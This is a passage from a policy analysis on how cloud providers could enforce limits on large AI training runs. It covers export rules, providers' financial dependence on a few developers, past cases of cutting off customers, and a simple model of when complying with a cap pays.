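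Her figures also show how little outsiders know about who rents these sites. She estimates that 32% of operating capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries is linked to China, but the share could reach 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. A regulator that needed to know every customer's identity would start with large gaps in its information.

Losing this capacity could hurt Chinese developers considerably. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign computing makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of the demand for foreign rentals is in Southeast Asia, so the region may supply roughly 15% of the computing power Chinese companies use. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad. American suppliers could not cut off that training, but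 the Chinese chips that Garcia Herrero compares are 55% to 75% slower than an H100.

The rule may also change for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on January 10. China controls most of the supply of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and could demand looser chip rules in return for access. The rule would be easy to trade away because a single administration wrote it in response to a scandal.

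### Turning the rule into a training cap

Some of the rule's provisions would suit a general cap. BIS uses a measure that providers can calculate from the chips they have assigned, treats connected sites as one, and requires a new license when the use changes. The 90-day period is a model for handling customers who already exceed a new limit. Case-by-case licensing would also let officials ask how large a planned training run is and approve it on condition that it stays within that size.

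But whether a company needs a license depends on where it has its headquarters. Moonshot needs one to use 800 H100s in Malaysia, even just to run a chatbot, while OpenAI can train a model of any size on more than a million H100-equivalents in Texas without being subject to any part of the rule. To enforce a cap, lawmakers would have to replace the headquarters test with one based on how much computing power the customer holds or how large its training run is.

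They would also have to choose a higher limit, because 12 million TPP for every customer would restrict thousands of ordinary businesses. A limit of about 8,000 H100s would keep a 10^26 FLOP run from finishing within a year. That equals 127 million TPP, more than ten times BIS's threshold. The higher limit would leave much less room for error, so providers would have to report their customers to a common register, which BIS has not created.

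The legal basis is also unsuitable for domestic use. BIS regulates exports and transfers abroad, but an American developer can train in the United States on chips that never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act wouldn't solve this, because it would only extend the definition of an export. Congress would need to regulate the use of computing power directly, whether rented or owned.

A domestic cap would also need a different penalty. Malaysian data center operators fear losing access to Nvidia's chips, but export restrictions would do little to a US site that already has its chips, and Google designs its own. Regulators would need the power to stop a training run or impose a fine large enough to matter to a hyperscaler. They also couldn't count on suppliers to react as quickly as in November, when Nvidia paused sales to four countries, because a domestic cap might require Nvidia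 to stop supplying one of its largest customers.

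## How cloud providers have treated their own customers

No law has yet required a cloud company to stop an American developer's training run, and no provider is publicly known to have stopped one by choice. The best available evidence of how providers would act under a training cap is what they stand to lose and how they have treated other customers.

### Dependence on a few developers

CoreWeave's two largest customers supplied 30% and 24% of its revenue in the quarter ending September 2026, according to a summary of its latest filing (Sean, 2026, *Customer Concentration, Explained*). The top two had supplied 65% in the first quarter of the year, and Microsoft alone supplied 62% in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). CoreWeave now depends less on its largest customers, but the largest still supplied $1.1 billion in the quarter, more than the $846 million CoreWeave owed in interest for the same period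 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

CoreWeave identifies these customers only by letter, but it names some of the companies whose contracts will bring in future revenue. Meta has placed orders of $14.2 billion and $21 billion, and OpenAI's orders had reached $22.4 billion by September 2025. Together these orders equal 43% of the $132.5 billion in signed contracts that Equibles, a site that indexes company filings, lists for CoreWeave at the end of September 2026. The two companies' actual share is lower if they have already paid for much of what they ordered, and higher if they have ordered more.

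CoreWeave warns investors in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) that its customers may face "restrictions on the total consumption of compute technology", which could reduce demand and harm its business.

Oracle depends even more on one developer. Its contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). That averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in fiscal 2025. In late 2025 the contract made up 57% of Oracle's $523 billion backlog of signed but undelivered business, based on the figures in *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. Microsoft, a much larger company, told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog.

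Oracle has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI. In November 2026 it raised about $9.9 billion by selling shares and $10.0 billion by selling notes at interest rates of 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Oracle would still owe interest on the notes if it closed OpenAI's account.

Oracle said in a November statement that OpenAI's Astra-6 was trained at its Abilene campus. A provider that advertises a customer's training run can hardly claim not to know about it, and has much less difficulty identifying the customer and workload. To enforce a limit, it would still have to be willing to stop the customer's next run.

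### Shareholders, rivals and self-policing

Several providers own shares in a developer and would gain from its success, and some train large models themselves. The table lists the stakes as the companies or court documents last described them. The percentages have probably changed, because both developers have since raised more money.

| Provider | Financial tie to OpenAI or Anthropic | Trains its own large models |
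|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); up to $5 billion pledged to Anthropic | Yes |
| Amazon | $8 billion invested in Anthropic by late 2024; up to $50 billion pledged to OpenAI in February 2026 | Yes |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic (early 2025) | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | None known | Yes |
| Oracle | None known | No |
| CoreWeave | Gave OpenAI $350 million of its own shares in 2025 | No |

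Unlike the other providers, which own stakes in their customers, CoreWeave gave OpenAI shares in itself as an incentive to sign a contract. This made OpenAI a part owner of the company that would have to police it.

Some AI developers are also becoming large cloud providers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX entered the research firm Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time. A law that required every large cloud company to enforce limits on AI training would therefore apply to Anthropic.

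Self-policing is weakest where the provider and the developer have the same chief executive. If Google's cloud staff found that a DeepMind training run would exceed the limit, they would have to report their own employer, whereas Oracle's staff would be reporting another company. Google's staff would also have to ask their employer to abandon a project it had already approved, and they could not cite a contract or blame an outside customer.

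A provider that competes with its customer has an incentive to interpret the rules strictly. SpaceXAI rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic while training its own Grok models, so it could gain by interrupting Anthropic's work. Microsoft, with its large stake in OpenAI, would have more reason to be lenient. A regulator would need to hear appeals from developers as well as catch providers that ignore violations.

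### Refusals of service

Cloud companies do sometimes turn customers away, and they can be quick about it.

| Provider and customer | Source of the pressure | Time taken | Did the refusal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | A US senator | A day after his staff contacted Amazon | Yes, but WikiLeaks moved to a Swedish host the same day |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Amazon employees and public anger after the attack on the US Capitol | Four days after the attack | Yes, but Parler was online elsewhere about five weeks later |
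| Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200, 2025 | Journalists, employees and investors | 50 days after the first article | Yes, for some services |
| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025 | European Union sanctions | Four days after the sanctions | No, Microsoft restored service about eight days later |
| DayOne and Speedmatrix, 2026 | US Entity List | One day to start telling lenders, up to 90 days to end the relationship | Still under way in early December |

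Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks days after the group began publishing secret US diplomatic cables. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked the company about WikiLeaks, but no court or agency had ordered Amazon to remove it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and cited its terms of service, which required customers to own the rights to their content.

Amazon also enforced its terms of service against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. Amazon had been sending Parler examples of violent posts for weeks, and after the Capitol attack it gave about a day's notice before suspending service. Parler sued, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore service.

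The two cases suggest that a provider's standard contract can let it act within days. They also show that one provider's refusal achieves little when other companies will take the customer. A frontier developer needs far more machines than a social network and would have more trouble replacing them, but one that already rents from several providers would still have machines from the others.

In May 2025, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its products to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a second review, and in September it shut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. The Israeli military kept its other contracts with Microsoft.

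Microsoft said its reviewers used the company's own business records, including how much storage the customer was using in the Netherlands, and did not open the customer's files. They found support for parts of the Guardian's account. The same method is useful for enforcing a training cap, and Heim and colleagues want providers to check declarations about training against similar records.

Microsoft found the evidence only after journalists had told it where to look. The unit had reportedly moved its data by then, within days of the first article. A developer with 50 days' warning could complete more than half of a 90-day training run, or copy its latest checkpoint to another provider.

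Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, and on July 22 Microsoft cut off its access to email, messaging and its own data. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required this, and asked the Delhi High Court to intervene. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, before the court had ruled.

Microsoft went further than Nayara thought the law required, then backed down within days of being sued. A leading AI developer would have better lawyers and a much larger contract it could threaten to cancel. Lawmakers who want providers to act fast should therefore protect providers from claims by customers they cut off in good faith. Otherwise, a provider that is unsure whether a training run is over the limit will probably let it continue.

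The eviction of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, is the only one of these cases that involves a company renting out AI chips. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several of its units on the Entity List. *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, says that the landlord, DayOne, began telling its lenders the next day that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which rented 18 megawatts.

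*DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DayOne was the second landlord to drop Megaspeed and planned to complete the split within 90 days. The account depends on unnamed sources, and *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (Coglianese, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

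DayOne acted quickly once the government had named the tenant, but it had been slow to judge the tenant for itself. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. DayOne also had a particular reason to reassure investors because it had been preparing to go public. It has put those plans on hold, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

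Even a prompt eviction can be slow compared with a training run. Eighteen megawatts can power about 12,400 H100s with their servers and networking, which could do about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the utilization assumed earlier. Enforcing a cap would require an order to stop computing immediately, separate from the deadline for a tenant to remove its machines.

None of the five customers accounted for much of its provider's income. Speedmatrix's space is small compared with DayOne's Nusajaya site alone. DayOne will face a harder test with its main tenants, which are linked to China and now need licenses.

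### Serving whoever the law allows

Cloud providers have generally gone ahead with a sale when it was legal and the customer was not involved in a scandal. The Information reported in July 2024 that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies servers with A100 and H100 chips at data centers outside China. This was legal, although the US government's reason for banning exports of those chips to China was well known.

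Whether one reads this as bad faith or as ordinary obedience to the law, it suggests that providers will follow the wording of a cap and will not try to guess its purpose. If a cap applied to each provider separately, several would probably each supply the maximum to the same developer and consider themselves compliant.

This literal approach has some value for a regulator, because a provider that sells right up to a clear limit may also stop there, especially if its competitors must stop there too. Providers relied on judgment when they refused to serve WikiLeaks and Parler, and they can apply judgment unevenly and change it under pressure. A numerical limit gives them much less room to do so.

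### Nvidia's revenue quota

Providers also have to satisfy their suppliers. In November 2026 Nvidia demanded that its overseas cloud partners earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. The demand came from a private company, but a neocloud that ignores it risks losing the chips it needs to grow.

The quota limits the share of a provider's revenue that comes from Chinese customers, not the amount of computing power they use. Suppose a provider earns $80 million from China and $20 million elsewhere. It can comply by cutting its Chinese revenue to $19 million, or by raising its other revenue to a little over $83 million without reducing service to any Chinese customer. The quota's effect also depends on whether Nvidia counts a Chinese company's payments as Chinese revenue when they come through a subsidiary in Singapore.

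A similar quota could help enforce a domestic cap. If no customer could supply more than, say, 15% of a provider's revenue, each provider could better afford to refuse one. CoreWeave's largest customer supplies twice that share. But developers would have to spread their work over more providers, which would make their total use harder to add up.

Nvidia is unlikely to impose such a quota in the United States unless the law requires it. Limiting Chinese users abroad protected its legal position and its relations with Washington, but a cap on American developers would limit its own best market. Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave.

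### When does compliance pay?

A simple model helps to separate the easy cases from the hard ones. A provider that cares only about money complies when

p × F > L

where p is the chance that the authorities detect a violation, F is the total penalty and L is the profit the provider gives up by refusing the customer. F includes fines, lost loans and lost chip supplies. The chance of detection that makes compliance worthwhile is L divided by F. If L is larger than F, no chance of detection is high enough.

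**A small tenant.** Take a landlord with an 18-megawatt tenant like Speedmatrix. If the rent is $100 per kilowatt per month and half of it is profit, the landlord earns $10.8 million a year from the tenant. Suppose it needs a year to find a replacement, and that keeping a blacklisted tenant would cost it $200 million in lost loans and chip deliveries for its other tenants. Then:

10.8 ÷ 200 = 5.4%

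The landlord should comply if it thinks the chance of detection is above 5.4%. The rent, the profit margin and the $200 million are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Any lender can read the Entity List, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. The landlord would therefore evict the tenant even if the penalty were only $11 million.

If CoreWeave's two largest customers were a single developer, that developer would pay about $7.9 billion a year, or 54% of CoreWeave's revenue at the rate of the September quarter. CoreWeave's direct costs of providing service were 34% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Even if losing the developer saved CoreWeave all the direct costs of serving it, CoreWeave would give up about $5.2 billion a year, because it would have to keep paying for the chips and the debt.

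Under the 2024 proposal, the maximum civil penalty for a 10^26 FLOP run would have been about $500 million. CoreWeave would be better off paying that than losing the customer, even if it were certain to get caught. The table shows how this comparison changes with the size of the penalty and what the provider loses.

| Situation | Profit given up | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
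| Small tenant, replaced after a year | $10.8 million | $200 million | 5.4% |
| Main customer leaves for a year, fine based on one run | $5.2 billion | $500 million | Never worthwhile |
| Main customer leaves, provider rents out the chips again after a month | $430 million | $500 million | 86% |
| Main customer leaves for a year, fine based on a year's payments | $5.2 billion | $15.8 billion | 33% |
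| Main customer stays, provider refuses one run | $164 million | $500 million | 33% |

How much a provider loses by cutting off a developer depends heavily on how fast it can rent out the chips again. Oracle's managers say they can reassign AI capacity from one customer to another within hours. In the tight market of late 2026, a neocloud that lost a developer might find new customers quickly. But a cap would apply to all the largest developers at once, which would reduce demand just when the provider needed it, and few other customers can use 100,000 linked chips.

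A fine based on the whole account would be large enough, but the threat of it may not be credible. CoreWeave's assets exceeded its debts by only $4.8 billion at the end of March 2026, and its market value was about $30 billion in November. A government might hesitate to impose a $15.8 billion fine that would bankrupt a major supplier of computing power, and the fine would deter managers less if they expected that hesitation.

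In the better approach, shown in the last row, the provider refuses the oversized run but keeps serving the developer, which can use the same chips for permitted work. The provider then loses no more than the profit on a contract of about $250 million, and the loss may be close to zero. This works only if the developer doesn't respond by moving its future business to a more lenient competitor, so every large provider would have to face the same order, ideally on the same day.

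The model leaves out the fact that managers fear prison as well as fines, that employees may leak or resign, and that a company that wants government contracts has a reputation to protect. Microsoft limited its service to Unit 8200 even though it faced no fine for providing it.

### Is a legal duty enough?

On one view, a clear legal duty would be mostly enough to make cloud providers enforce limits on AI training, because their lenders and suppliers would also hold them to it. Banks and Nvidia acted on the November rule before BIS had punished anyone, which supports this view. A cloud company that needs new chips and loans every few months has a strong reason to avoid appearing to break the law. CoreWeave, for example, had $24.9 billion of debt at the end of March 2026.

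DayOne's lenders had little to gain from an 18-megawatt tenant and much to lose from US penalties. But the people who finance CoreWeave or Oracle expect the largest developers' payments to cover the interest, and they might lose more if the provider cut off such a customer than if it were fined. They would have reason to favor compliance only if the penalty threatened the provider's whole business.

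Some customers are financing cloud providers in place of lenders. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter of 2026, more than the cash its operations produced, and Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave expects another $9 billion in prepayments. Oracle also plans to rely on prepayments and on hardware that customers supply. A developer can demand its money back if it has paid in advance, or ask for the machines if it owns them.

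Skeptics argue that no provider will stop its largest customer unless an outside inspector is watching. The figures on how much providers depend on their largest customers make this plausible, and it is almost certainly true of a company that would have to stop its own lab. Every customer that providers refused was small, so the refusals are weak evidence against this view. They don't prove it either, because no provider has yet had a legal duty to refuse a large customer. TD Bank's long failure to meet a clear duty, despite supervision, is some evidence for the skeptics' view.

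But inspectors alone would not be enough. In the model, an inspector raises the chance of detection. Even certain detection would not make a $500 million penalty outweigh a $5.2 billion loss. The inspector would also need the power to order a halt to the run, so that the provider no longer had to choose between keeping its customer and obeying the law. A provider under such an order could tell the developer it had no choice, and it would have less reason to fear losing the account if its competitors were under the same order.

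Each provider's duties could then depend on its interests. Companies like Oracle and CoreWeave, which don't train frontier models, could reasonably report how much computing capacity their largest customers hold and withhold chips from any training run that lacks approval. A false report is easier to prove than a failure of judgment, and reporting a customer hurts a provider much less than losing it. Inspectors could focus on checking those reports against power use and chip deliveries.

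If Google, Meta or SpaceXAI stopped training a model, it would give up the value of the model itself, which could be far greater than that of any rental contract. A fine based on the price of computing power would do little to deter these companies. The law would have to put the duty directly on the developer, with inspectors at its sites and penalties larger than the gain from finishing the model.
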